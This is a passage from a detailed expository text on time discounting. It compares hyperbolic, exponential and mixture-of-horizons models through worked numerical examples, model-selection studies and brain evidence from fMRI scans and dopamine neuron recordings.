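On average, her estimate is μ + D(t)(u - μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, the value a hyperbolic discounter would give the reward. With α = 0.25 per day, she values 12 euros tomorrow at 9.60 on average, so she usually takes 10 today. She waits more often when both dates are ten days further away. An economist fitting a discounting model to her choices would recover the hyperbola and wrongly conclude that she cares less about the future.

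In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a person changes her mind because she sees the near future more clearly. They compare her to a driver who notices a distant pothole. On a common scale of harm, swerving now rates 2 and hitting this pothole rates 4, but most potholes rate about 1. She sees this one so poorly from a distance that she should give what she sees a weight of only 0.1. Her average estimate of the harm is 1 + 0.1 · (4 - 1) = 1.3, which is less than 2, so she drives on and hits it. She has no self-control problem, and she would not pay to restrict her later choices, because she expects to know more when the time comes.

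Gabaix and Laibson's account explains why patience changes with knowledge and attention, which a mixture with fixed weights does not. They cite experiments by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. In an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues, people who had an hour to think before dividing up work chose more patiently. The account also predicts that someone may be patient in a field she knows and impatient in one she doesn't, which fits the weak correlations between how people discount money and how they discount health.

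How well this explanation fits choices about money depends on μ, the mean of a person's prior expectation. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ will often be close to zero because good and bad events are both common, and because even a pleasant event uses up time a person could spend on something else. But the woman knows both payments are worth having. If her prior is centred on the value of 10 euros, she sees tomorrow's 12 as worth 10 + 0.8 · 2 = 11.60 on average and usually waits. Rewards worth less than μ even look better the further away they are. For her to discount exponentially, the variance of her errors would have to grow exponentially with delay.

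Demand for commitment is a further difficulty. Gabaix and Laibson note that most experiments have found weak demand and little willingness to pay for it, which fits their account. But in the work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who had shown present bias tended to accept commitment when it was free. If they had simply expected to know more later, they would have had a reason to refuse.

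### Rewards that grow

The delay may also change the reward itself. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a rule for someone deciding when to collect a growing reward. If the reward is R(t) and she discounts exponentially at rate r, the value of collecting it at time t is R(t)e^(-rt). This value rises as long as the reward's proportional growth rate, R′(t)/R(t), exceeds r, so she should wait until the two are equal and then collect.

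Suppose that a reward grows by the same amount each day, so that it is worth t on day t, and that r is 0.05 per day. Its growth rate is 1/t, which falls to 0.05 on day 20. A five-day wait is worthwhile if the reward grows by more than a factor of e^(0.25), or 1.284:

| Choice | Growth of the reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 or day 20 | 1.333 | wait |
| Day 20 or day 25 | 1.250 | collect |
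| Day 25 or day 30 | 1.200 | collect |

Her choice reverses although her discount rate is constant, but in the opposite direction from usual, because she waits for the nearer pair of dates and not for the more distant ones. The usual reversal would require proportional growth that speeds up with time. The woman with a daily discount factor of 0.8 would take 10 euros today over 12 tomorrow, but would wait on day ten if the later payment had risen to 13. Most experiments hold both amounts fixed, and exponential discounting then cannot produce a reversal. Tannira and Bettencourt obtain a hyperbola only by averaging over uncertain hazard rates, as Sozou did, and do not derive quasi-hyperbolic present bias.

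Their argument is stronger as a warning about inferring discount rates. An observer who overestimates how fast a reward grows will also overestimate how impatient a person is. If an investment has average growth g and volatility σ, and its owner has relative risk aversion η, the growth rate that matters to her is g - ησ²/2. With average growth of 8% a year, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 3, that rate is 2%. She should sell if her discount rate is 3%, but an observer who ignored the risk would infer a rate above 8%. Similarly, an observer who ignored spoilage would infer steeper discounting for food than for money. But spoilage at a constant rate only adds to the exponential rate, so it cannot explain a preference reversal.

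The same approach explains why many people bring losses forward. Suppose that a person discounts at 0.05 per day and that each day of waiting for a loss also costs her a fraction κ of the loss in dread. The total burden of a loss due after t days, as a fraction of the same loss today, is

e^(-0.05t) + (κ/0.05)(1 - e^(-0.05t))

Without dread, a loss twenty days away has a weight of 0.37. With dread at κ = 0.025, the weight is 0.68, so she seems to discount losses less than gains. At κ = 0.075 it is 1.32, and she would rather suffer the loss today. Dread produces both results with one discount rate, whereas a mixture would need separate weights for gains and losses.

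### Immediate food and work

Each explanation accounts for something that a mixture with fixed weights does not, but each also has a characteristic difficulty:

| Explanation | Explains, unlike a mixture | Hard for it |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive discounting | choice cycles | reversals as a fixed pair of dates approaches |
| Compressed time | less hyperbolic choices after thinking about duration | different β for money and for food or work |
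| Difficult valuations | hyperbolic answers without any delay | changes between plans and choices on the day |
| Rules of thumb | greater patience for larger sums, without a special utility function | reversals in animals |
| Imprecise forecasts | greater patience with experience or reflection | demand for commitment |
| Growing rewards | collecting after an initial wait | reversals between fixed amounts |

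The experiment on tedious work by Augenblick and colleagues is a demanding test of all these explanations. When participants reconsidered their plans on the day, the gap between the dates and the arithmetic were the same as before, so subadditivity and difficult valuations don't explain why they put off work they had planned to do. Compressed time predicts a change of plan, because the week between the two dates feels longer once it is about to begin, but the week should feel just as long when people are dividing money, and participants who divided cash hardly changed their plans. Imprecise forecasts could make next week's work seem milder than today's, although the unpleasantness of a task that takes under a minute should not be very hard to foresee.

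A mixture of discount factors can match the changes of plan about work by putting enough weight on a low factor. With the same weights, it would predict similar changes for cash. Its defenders must either let the weights depend on the reward or argue that people do not treat cash as something to consume on the day they receive it. Someone who explains the work results with a single hyperbolic curve can make the second argument too.

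## Testing several horizons against a single curve

A mixture of discount factors has to be tested against the single curve, D(t), that it adds up to. Someone with no separate horizons who applied that curve directly would value every dated payment the same as someone who used the mixture, so both would make the same choices if neither made mistakes. Offering instalments does not distinguish them, because valuing all the instalments with each factor and adding the weighted results gives the same total as multiplying each instalment by D(t). Asking again later does not distinguish them either, unless the weights have changed.

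Experiments can still test narrower claims. A mixture of a few horizons produces a curve shaped slightly differently from a hyperbola, and it implies that a series of payments is worth the sum of the payments, each discounted separately. If the horizons are separate, some circumstances might also change their weights without changing the horizons themselves.

### Which curve fits best

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, so researchers penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted curve. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the same except that it multiplies the number of parameters by ln n instead of 2, where n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better on both.

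In *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers*, Peters, Miedl and Büchel (2012) fitted five curves to the choices of 198 healthy people and 17 pathological gamblers. Each choice was between 20 euros immediately and a larger sum up to about six months later. The last column shows how much of the variation in a typical healthy person's valuations each curve explained, before any penalty.

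| Curve | D(t) | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(-kt) | 0.814 |
| Simple hyperbola | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.876 |
| Hyperboloid | 1/(1 + kt)^s | 0.953 |
| Hyperbola with delay raised to a power | 1/(1 + kt^s) | 0.957 |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(-(at)^b) | 0.961 |

The hyperboloid is the generalised hyperbola in another notation. Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec proposed the constant sensitivity curve in 2007, in which b measures how strongly a person responds to differences in delay. This curve had the best AIC for about 40% of people, more than any other curve, and BIC gave similar results. The three curves with two parameters beat the other two even after the penalty for extra parameters, but the three performed about equally well.

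The winning curve is itself a mixture of exponentials if b is at most 1, as it was for most people. The median b was between 0.5 and 0.6 in the healthy groups, which implies a wide spread of discount rates. About 17% of people had an estimated b above 1, which no mixture of exponentials can produce, although noisy answers could push the estimate above 1 for someone whose true b was lower.

Peters and colleagues did not fit the quasi-hyperbolic model separately, because the constant-sensitivity model can approximate its continuous-time version. Two other studies did fit it. In *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice*, the model's AIC was -11.22, compared with -9.57 for the simple hyperbola and -8.86 for the exponential. In *Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity*, its average BIC was 106.5, compared with 111.5 for the simple hyperbola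 and 130.1 for the exponential. The quasi-hyperbolic model is a mixture of two discount factors, one of them zero, so these results favour two horizons over one. But they don't show that two horizons do better than a hyperboloid, which was harder to beat in the comparison by Peters and colleagues.

The direct competitor is the double exponential, with two ordinary discount rates β and δ and a weight ω between 0 and 1:

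D(t) = ω·e^(-βt) + (1 - ω)·e^(-δt)

Here β is a rate, not the present-bias factor of the quasi-hyperbolic model. *Towards a General Model of Temporal Discounting* (van den Bos and McClure, 2012) argues for moving beyond the hyperbola because many circumstances alter people's discount rates and the hyperbola does not account for them. In a double exponential, such circumstances could change ω. Researchers have seldom tested the double exponential on much data. Wulff and van den Bos (2018) described their comparison as the first to include it with a large data set.

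### Flexibility that parameter counts miss

Two curves with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of data they fit. Constant sensitivity can describe both decreasing and increasing impatience, while the generalised hyperbola can describe only decreasing impatience, yet AIC and BIC penalise them equally. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, applies a different penalty, based on the principle of minimum description length (MDL). The score is

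MDL = -ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve) + C

To calculate C, one finds the highest probability that any version of the curve gives to each data set the experiment could have produced, adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm of the sum. A curve that could have fitted almost any data set therefore gets a large penalty, however few parameters it has.

Cueva simulated experiments in which people valued rewards at ten delays, with some random error. When a generalised hyperbola generated the data, AIC and BIC identified it in 62% of the simulations and selected constant sensitivity in the rest. MDL identified the hyperbola more than 99% of the time. Cross-validation, which fits each curve to part of the data and tests it on the remainder, identified it 58% of the time. When the data came from a constant sensitivity curve with increasing impatience,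 which a hyperbola cannot reproduce, every method identified the correct curve at least 90% of the time.

Some of the people whom Peters and colleagues assigned to constant sensitivity may therefore have been generalised hyperbolic discounters. The simulations used one setting for each curve and a different set of delays, so they can't be used to estimate how many. This correction matters less than it seems for the question of several horizons, because the generalised hyperbola and a constant sensitivity curve with b below 1 are both mixtures, with different distributions of rates.

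Cueva also re-analysed valuations by 67 people at six delays between three months and four years, collected by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues. The fit is the logarithm of the probability that each curve gave to the data, and subtracting it from the penalty gives the MDL score:

| Curve | Fit | MDL penalty | MDL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50.21 | 6.03 | -44.18 |
| Generalised hyperbola | 53.85 | 7.31 | -46.54 |
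| Constant sensitivity | 54.15 | 8.25 | -45.90 |

Constant sensitivity scored best on AIC, BIC and cross-validation, but the hyperbola scored best on MDL. The hyperbola's lead of 0.64 corresponds to a probability ratio of less than two to one. The analysis also fitted one curve to all 67 people together, so the exponential's worse scores do not show that any individual discounted hyperbolically.

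Cueva did not test a double exponential. This model has three parameters, one more than the hyperboloid, so AIC and BIC would penalise it more. But it can produce only decreasing impatience, and over a limited range of delays many of its curves are close to hyperboloids. An MDL comparison might therefore penalise it less than AIC and BIC, which count parameters.

### Series of payments

Most of these experiments offered one payment at a time. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, used series of payments to compare two ways in which a learning system could arrive at a hyperbola. One averages many exponential discounters, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed. The other works backwards from the reward one step at a time, without exponentials. For a single reward R, its rule is

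V_t = V_(t+1) / (1 + k·V_(t+1)/R)

where V_t is the value at time t. One step before the reward the value is R/(1 + k), and two steps before it is R/(1 + 2k), so the rule produces the hyperbola exactly.

The two systems value a series of payments differently. An average of exponentials discounts each payment separately and adds the results. In the recursive system, the discount at each step depends on the value of everything still to come relative to the total reward, so neighbouring payments raise each other's value and the series is worth more than the sum of its payments valued separately.

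Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people, nearly all students, to choose between an immediate sum and a delayed series of three payments of 1,000 dollars. The payments were one year or five years apart, and the first came after three months to seven years. The participants also considered single payments of 1,000 and 3,000 dollars. All the money was hypothetical. The researchers estimated what each series was worth to each person by adjusting the immediate sum over 14 choices, and obtained 28 valuations per person.

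| Model | Average BIC | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Additive hyperboloid | 321.87 | 5 |
| Package model | 322.37 | 3 |
| Additive hyperbola | 324.61 | 2 |
| Additive exponential | 325.85 | 7 |
| Recursive hyperbola | 327.02 | 3 |
| Recursive hyperbola with an extra parameter | 327.85 | 0 |
| Serial model | 333.76 | 5 |

The additive hyperbola fitted significantly better than the recursive one. Because the data were noisy, Zarr and colleagues checked that their method could tell the two models apart. They generated artificial answers from each model with the same amount of noise, and both times the model that had generated the answers fitted better.

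The additive hyperbola outperformed the recursive model, which supports the idea that people discount each payment separately and add up the results. But the experiment did not test whether that discounting came from several exponentials. The researchers fitted a hyperbola as a convenient substitute for the average of several exponentials, since the two make identical predictions. A single exponential is also additive. It was the best model for more people than any other, and its average BIC did not differ significantly from the additive hyperbola's.

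The package model discounts the later payments back to the date of the first, then discounts the whole package back to today. Suppose k is 0.08 per month and the payments come a year apart, starting a year from now. The second payment then has a weight of 1/1.96², or 0.26. If people discounted each payment separately from today, its weight would be 1/(1 + 24k), or 0.34. A mixture with fixed weights must give a payment in two years the same weight whatever other payments accompany it, so it cannot reproduce the package model. The data did not distinguish the package model from the additive hyperboloid (p = 0.74). The package model did better than the simple additive hyperbola, but the p-value of 0.0028 just missed the threshold of 0.0024 that Zarr and colleagues had set to allow for their many comparisons.

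### A task that favours exponential choices

If each person's mixture had the same weights in every task, the shape of her discounting should not depend on the task. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) found that most people's discounting was close to exponential in one task. Twenty men repeatedly chose between 5 yen after a short wait and 20 yen after a longer one, and kept what they earned. They filled in a mosaic on a screen by pressing a button every 1.5 seconds, and the number of empty patches showed how long the wait would be. The session had a fixed length, so time spent on one reward left less for others.

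The task can test the shape of the discount curve in the same way as Mazur's experiments with pigeons. Because the large reward is four times the small one, a hyperbolic discounter would wait four extra seconds for the large reward for each extra second of delay to the small one, while an exponential discounter would wait only one. The participants' average was 1.1 seconds. Their average discount rate was 0.26 per second, close to the 0.25 that Schweighofer and colleagues calculated would earn the most money.

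This pattern can also be explained without discounting. If a participant counts each second as 2.5 yen of lost earnings, the extra 15 yen are worth exactly six more seconds, whether the small reward takes one second or three. With only two sizes of reward, this rule leads to the same choices as exponential discounting. It is also a natural way to maximise earnings in a fixed time, so the result may show that people are good at budgeting time rather than that they have one discount factor.

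Schweighofer and colleagues also fitted a mixture directly. They used 21 discount rates, from 0 to 1 per second in steps of 0.05, and allowed each any non-negative weight. The fitted weights had a narrow peak between 0.13 and 0.35 per second for all 20 men. Seven of the men also had a second peak at 0.75 or 1 per second, which the researchers interpret as an extra preference for rewards available within a single step of the task, much like present bias.

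This is hard to reconcile with a mixture whose weights never change. Choices about delayed money suggest that people put substantial weight on horizons of weeks or months. Anyone who does this should have shown a peak near a rate of zero, because a few seconds hardly matter over such a horizon. None of the 20 men did. The money experiments had different participants, but it would be surprising if all of these men lacked longer horizons. So either the weights change considerably with the task, or people value rewards in some other way when time is the resource they are spending.

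### How many exponentials can the data support?

A mixture of n exponentials has n rates and n - 1 independent weights, or 2n - 1 parameters. Two exponentials need three parameters, three need five and four need seven. Most of the data in Peters and colleagues' study came from 112 people, who each answered questions about at most seven delays, so a mixture of four exponentials would have at least as many parameters as each person had valuations.

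In practice the limit is lower. The median estimate of k for these people was 0.0112 per day. The table shows the later payment that a person whose discounting follows a hyperbola with this k would value the same as 20 euros now. The next column shows the equivalent payment for a person who puts 58% of the weight on a rate of 0.0033 per day and 42% on a rate of 0.0207, which are horizons of about 300 and 50 days. The last column shows the experiment's precision, which is the gap between accepted and rejected amounts at which the questions ended.

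| Delay | Hyperbola | Two exponentials | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.22 | 20.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 days | 20.45 | 20.43 | 1.50 |
| 7 days | 21.57 | 21.50 | 2.00 |
| 14 days | 23.14 | 23.04 | 2.00 |
| 30 days | 26.72 | 26.63 | 3.00 |
| 90 days | 40.16 | 40.31 | 4.00 |
| 180 days | 60.32 | 60.54 | 4.00 |

The hyperbola has infinitely many horizons, but two reproduce it to within 22 cents, so no statistical criterion could detect a third component in such data. Because a few isolated rates can approximate a broad spread, the one or two peaks that Schweighofer and colleagues found do not prove that a person has only one or two horizons.

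Even when two components are enough, the data may not determine what they are. Suppose one person gives 48.5% of the weight to a rate of 0.0025 per day and the rest to 0.0178, while another gives 67.5% to 0.004 and the rest to 0.0251. The first has horizons of about 400 and 57 days, and the second about 250 and 40. Their answers to these seven questions would differ by at most 1.12 euros, at 90 days, where the precision was 4 euros. A reward would lose half its value after almost the same delay for both, 87 and 92 days. An experimenter can therefore measure roughly how quickly a person discounts without learning the person's horizons or their weights.

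The hyperboloid has a milder form of this problem. Zarr and colleagues found that k and the exponent could compensate for each other so freely that the best-fitting k for two participants was a number with more than 300 digits. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) examined 11 models, including the double exponential, using the designs of three earlier experiments. They simulated choices from known parameter values, then fitted the models to those choices. How well the fits recovered the original values varied greatly with the model and the questions. Estimates for the same real person from different sets of questions were generally only weakly correlated.

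Longer delays help only somewhat in distinguishing two exponentials from a hyperbola. At a delay of two years, the two exponentials in the table imply that 20 euros now is worth 384 euros, while the hyperbola implies 184. But a researcher who had data at two years would choose different rates. With 30% of the weight on a rate of 0.0012 per day and 70% on 0.0125, a double exponential stays within about two percentage points of the hyperbola at every delay up to five years. In Zarr and colleagues' experiment, the average error was 272 dollars on totals of 1,000 or 3,000 dollars, far more than two percentage points. A typical set of one person's choices can thus support one exponential or two, but rarely has enough detail to identify both rates and the weight between them.

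### An experiment to tell them apart

A better test would measure patience far in the future, where the discount rate of a double exponential has settled at that of its longer horizon but the hyperbola's is still falling. An experimenter could offer 100 euros at various dates and ask how much a person would need to be paid to wait another 180 days. For the same hyperbola and the double exponential that best imitates it over five years, the answers should be:

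| The 100 euros are due | Hyperbola | Two horizons |
|---|---|---|
| today | 302 | 317 |
| in one year | 140 | 128 |
| in two years | 122 | 124 |
| in five years | 109 | 124 |
| in ten years | 105 | 124 |

Over the first two years, the two columns are similar. After that, the person with two horizons keeps giving the same answer while the hyperbolic discounter asks for less and less. The amounts are calculated as if value were proportional to money, but the contrast does not depend on this. If a reward loses the same proportion of its value to a person over every distant half-year, her answer must be constant whatever her utility function. Because the extra wait is always 180 days, subadditive discounting cannot produce a false difference between the rows. Read's formula, in which only the length of the wait matters, predicts the same answer on every row, including the first.

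The experimenter should fit each person's choices separately, and adaptive questioning would reduce the number of choices needed. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes an algorithm that uses the answers so far to choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In *On the functional form of temporal discounting*, Cavagnaro applies the same idea to comparing discount functions. An algorithm choosing between the curves in the table would select few questions about the first two years.

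If the answers kept falling as the delay grew to ten years, they would rule out these two horizons, but a third horizon of several decades could explain them. Answers that levelled off would rule out the hyperbola, but a person could still have a single discount function that levels off. People are also more likely to answer carelessly about hypothetical payments in ten years, and someone who sees no difference between five years and ten would give the same answer for both for that reason alone.

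To find evidence of separate components, the experimenter would have to change their weights. Suppose that hunger, time to reflect or some other treatment changes only ω. If F(t) is the short-sighted discount function and S(t) the far-sighted one, every treatment produces a curve of the form

D(t) = ω·F(t) + (1 - ω)·S(t)

With three treatments, the middle curve must then lie the same fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest at every delay. If ω is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, that fraction is always two thirds. If the treatments instead change the k of a hyperbola, the fraction varies with delay. With k at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 per day, it is 70% at a delay of one day but only 29% at thirty days. This test works even if F and S are not exponential, and it does not require an estimate of either. It does require a separate measurement of the utility function, which could come from choices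 between lotteries. The treatments must also be strong enough to move the curves well apart, because with weak treatments a hyperbola produces nearly constant fractions too.

Existing treatments may be too weak for this test. Peters and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 46 people made some choices after reminders of events in their own future, such as a planned holiday. When they fitted a simple hyperbola, they found that the reminders made people more patient (p = 0.016). When they fitted the constant sensitivity curve, neither parameter changed significantly, though b moved towards 1 (p = 0.07). A rise in b would mean that the spread of rates had narrowed, making the curve more nearly exponential, rather than that weight had simply shifted from one fixed horizon to another.

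## What brain recordings show about multiple timescales

Very different sets of discount factors can add up to almost the same discount function, so a person's choices rarely reveal which factors she uses. Brain recordings might reveal them more directly. If each factor has its own brain region or neurons, some signals should shrink quickly as the delay to a reward grows, and others slowly. Researchers have looked for such signals in brain scans of people choosing between payments and in the dopamine systems of mice and rats.

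### Separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany changes in neural activity. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen used it to scan 14 people as they chose between an earlier payment and a larger one at least two weeks later. The payments ranged from 5 to 40 dollars, and their dates ranged from the day of the session, at its end, to six weeks later. One randomly selected choice was actually paid.

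One hypothesis was that two brain systems produce the two parts of the beta-delta model, the discount factor of zero and the ordinary factor δ. A "beta system", made up of areas with many connections to dopamine neurons, would respond mainly to immediate rewards. A "delta system" in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which people use for planning and calculation, would respond to rewards at any delay.

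The scans seemed to show both systems. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and a few other areas were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Eight areas were active in every choice, whatever the delays. Some of these only process images or control movement, so the researchers checked which were more active in difficult decisions. The lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were more active in those decisions. The delta areas were more active than the beta areas when participants could have had money that day but chose to wait, and the two sets were about equally active when participants took the immediate payment.

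The evidence for the delta system doesn't establish that it discounts rewards at its own rate. People might use these areas more when they find a comparison difficult, whatever their discount function is. McClure's team acknowledged that their prediction about choices depended on activity reflecting only how much a system contributed to a decision, not the value it assigned to an option.

Another explanation for the beta system is that it tracks value in general. It would then also be more active for choices that include an immediate payment, because these are usually worth more to the person choosing. McClure's team tried to remove this effect by calculating the value of every choice at a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week. If people do not discount exponentially, this removes too little. Suppose someone discounts by 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t in weeks, and her better option is 20 dollars.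 Delaying it from today to two weeks from now lowers its value to her by 5.71 dollars, but the calculation allows for a loss of only 2.89. The remaining difference could look like a special response to immediate money.

In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison with thirsty participants, who chose between small amounts of juice or water with delays of minutes. The beta areas were again more active when a drink was available at once. When a second experiment delayed every drink by a further ten minutes, the extra activity for the earliest drinks disappeared. The result fits a system that responds only to immediate rewards, but a single hyperbola predicts something similar. With k = 0.25 per minute, a five-minute wait that starts now reduces a drink's value from 1 to 0.44. If the wait starts in ten minutes, the value falls only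 from 0.29 to 0.21, a difference that could easily be too small for a scanner to detect.

The two studies also differ in what counts as immediate. A ten-minute delay removed the effect for juice, but money counted as immediate even though participants weren't paid until the end of the session and had to wait even longer to spend it. If a short-sighted component explains both results, its horizon must depend on the type of reward.

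### A single value signal

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, kept the immediate payment the same in every choice and varied the amount and delay of the other one. They estimated a separate discount rate for each participant and used it to calculate what each delayed payment was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. McClure's team had assigned all three areas to the beta system, but if they responded only to immediate rewards, they should have been equally active throughout.

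This is strong evidence against a beta system with a discount factor of exactly zero, but not against one that is short-sighted. The person in the earlier example puts 42% of the weight on a horizon of about 50 days and 58% on one of about 300 days. Across delays of 1, 7, 14, 30, 90 and 180 days, the value of a fixed reward at her short horizon alone correlates at 0.99 with its total value to her, and its value at her long horizon alone correlates at 0.98. A brain area that carried only one component would therefore look as if it carried the total. If she uses a mixture, there should also be a signal for the total somewhere in her brain, because she has to add up the components before she can choose.

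Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, added choices with no immediate option. Activity in the same areas tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards. To explain the choices, they proposed that value declines hyperbolically from the date of the soonest available reward instead of from today. If that reward comes at date S, one at a later date L has the weight

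D = 1/(1 + k(L - S))

With k = 0.25 per day, the woman choosing between 10 euros today and 12 tomorrow values the 12 at 9.60 and takes the 10. When the dates are ten and eleven days away, she compares the same two numbers and again takes the 10. The only delay that matters is the one between the rewards, as in Read's formula for subadditive discounting, and no mixture of different discount factors can reproduce this pattern.

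The choices are therefore stronger evidence against the mixture than the scans are, but they come from few people. In an experiment described in Glimcher, Kable and Louie's *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, ten participants made between 576 and 720 choices each. Their choices fit neither the standard model nor models in which a short-sighted and a far-sighted self compete. But in larger groups, such as those in Halevy's comparison, some people show decreasing impatience, so the formula may describe only part of the population.

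Later scans mostly support a common value signal. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, found that choosing a smaller, sooner reward and tracking subjective value involved largely the same areas, including the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex. It found no area that was consistently more active when people chose to wait, as a delta system should have been. However, waiting may take different kinds of effort in different experiments, and a meta-analysis can only find areas that recur across them.

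*Delay discounting without decision-making* fits McClure's hypothesis better. Participants considered single rewards without choosing between them. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala responded differently to immediate rewards than to delayed ones, but responses in these areas and the ventral striatum did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. Under a hyperbola with k = 0.0112 per day, the median in the study by Peters and colleagues, a reward keeps 90% of its value after 10 days and 47% after 100. A signal that tracked value should therefore have changed much more between 10 and 100 days than between no delay and 10 days. But participants may have ignored the length of the delays because they had no decision to make.

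A correlation between brain activity and discounted value does not establish that a person discounts each option. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* compared a model in which people value each option separately with one in which they compare the amounts and the delays directly, as in the rules of thumb that Ericson and colleagues tested. The striatum encoded the strength of preference in the first model, but the two models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.66. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, which reviews the earlier scanning studies, reports no agreement on what each brain area contributes. It considers whether the brain represents the delay and the utility of a reward separately, which would require two signals but only one horizon.

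### Timescales across the striatum

A brain could also have a range of horizons instead of two systems. In 2004 Saori Tanaka and colleagues scanned people learning a task in which some actions brought an immediate reward and others required small losses before a larger gain. They used several discount factors to calculate the reward a learner would predict at each moment, then looked for the prediction that best matched the activity in each part of the brain. In the striatum, predictions with low factors matched activity towards the bottom and front, and those with high factors matched activity towards the top and back.

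This result is closer than McClure's to what a mixture requires, because the researchers fitted discount factors to the signals themselves. But predictions at similar discount factors rise and fall together, so the map is stronger evidence for an ordering from short to long timescales than for any particular factor. Participants also learned from outcomes a few seconds apart, so the map provides no direct evidence of how they would value a payment next month.

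Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007), in *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, tested whether serotonin could shift the balance between timescales. They gave participants diets with low, normal or high amounts of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, and scanned them while they chose between small, early rewards and larger, later ones. According to *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*, a systematic review, low serotonin strengthened activity related to short-term prediction in the ventral striatum, while high serotonin strengthened activity related to long-term prediction in the dorsal striatum. In 2008 Nicolas Schweighofer and colleagues reported that participants with low serotonin also chose the small, early rewards more often and discounted delayed rewards more steeply.

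If serotonin only shifted weight between fixed horizons, the three diets could serve as the three treatments needed to detect a mixture. But Schweighofer's team summarised each condition with a single discount rate, so their result is equally consistent with a shift in weights and a change in one horizon.

Serotonin might affect how long a delay feels rather than how people value the future. Higher serotonin activity sped up the internal clock in most of the immediate-timing experiments that found a significant effect, according to the review of time perception. A faster clock should make delays feel longer and people less patient. Schweighofer found the opposite, so this effect alone cannot explain his result.

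Another possibility is that serotonin helps an animal keep waiting once it has started. *Activation of the central serotonergic system* reports that serotonin neurons in rats were more active while the animals kept their noses in a port, expecting food or water after a delay. It interprets this as support for the idea that serotonin lengthens the timescale over which an animal evaluates rewards. However, the same activity could help a rat sit still without changing how much it values the reward. If a treatment increased waiting through self-control, the result would not be evidence for or against a mixture of discount factors.

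### What a dopamine neuron signals

Recordings from single neurons can measure discounting more directly than scans. The most detailed evidence comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which fire briefly when something about a reward is better than expected. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* defines a reward prediction error as the reward received minus the reward predicted. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* recounts that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues first described this firing pattern in monkeys.

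In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the prediction includes discounted future rewards. The error on moving from one moment to the next is

error = r + γV(next) - V(now)

where r is any reward that arrives and V is the value of the rewards still to come. The learner raises its estimate of V(now) after a positive error and lowers it after a negative one.

Suppose a mouse has learned that an odour predicts water three seconds later. If the water is worth 10 and γ is 0.5 per second, smelling the odour raises the mouse's estimate from about zero to 10 · 0.5³ = 1.25, and the neuron fires in proportion to that increase. When the water arrives on time, there is no error, because the mouse expected it. The neuron's responses to odours that predict different delays show its discount function.

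The formula also describes how the circuit behaves under direct stimulation. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* examined dopamine neurons and the striatal neurons that drive them. If the striatal input stays constant at V, the formula gives an error of γV - V, or -(1 - γ)V, which should be negative whenever γ is below 1 and more negative when the input is stronger. During long trains of stimulation, the dopamine response settled below zero and fell further as the stimulation frequency rose. This suggests that a discount factor can be a property of the circuit's wiring.

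### A different factor for each neuron

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured the discount factors of individual dopamine neurons in mice. They identified the neurons by engineering them to respond to light. In the first task, a mouse smelled one of four odours, which predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons in eight mice and analysed the 50 that met their criteria for activity and fit. On average, the neurons responded less to odours that predicted longer delays, but the rate of decline varied widely between neurons. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay.

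The fitted discount factors had a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. The table shows the weight water would get at each delay with a discount factor at the mean, one standard deviation below it and one standard deviation above it. The last column averages the three weights.

| Delay | Factor 0.35 | Factor 0.56 | Factor 0.77 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
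| 1.5 seconds | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 3.75 seconds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 9.375 seconds | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

At the shortest delay, the average weight is almost the same as the weight at the mean discount factor, but at the longest delay it is about seven times as large. An animal that added up these neurons' valuations would therefore show decreasing impatience, even though each neuron discounted exponentially.

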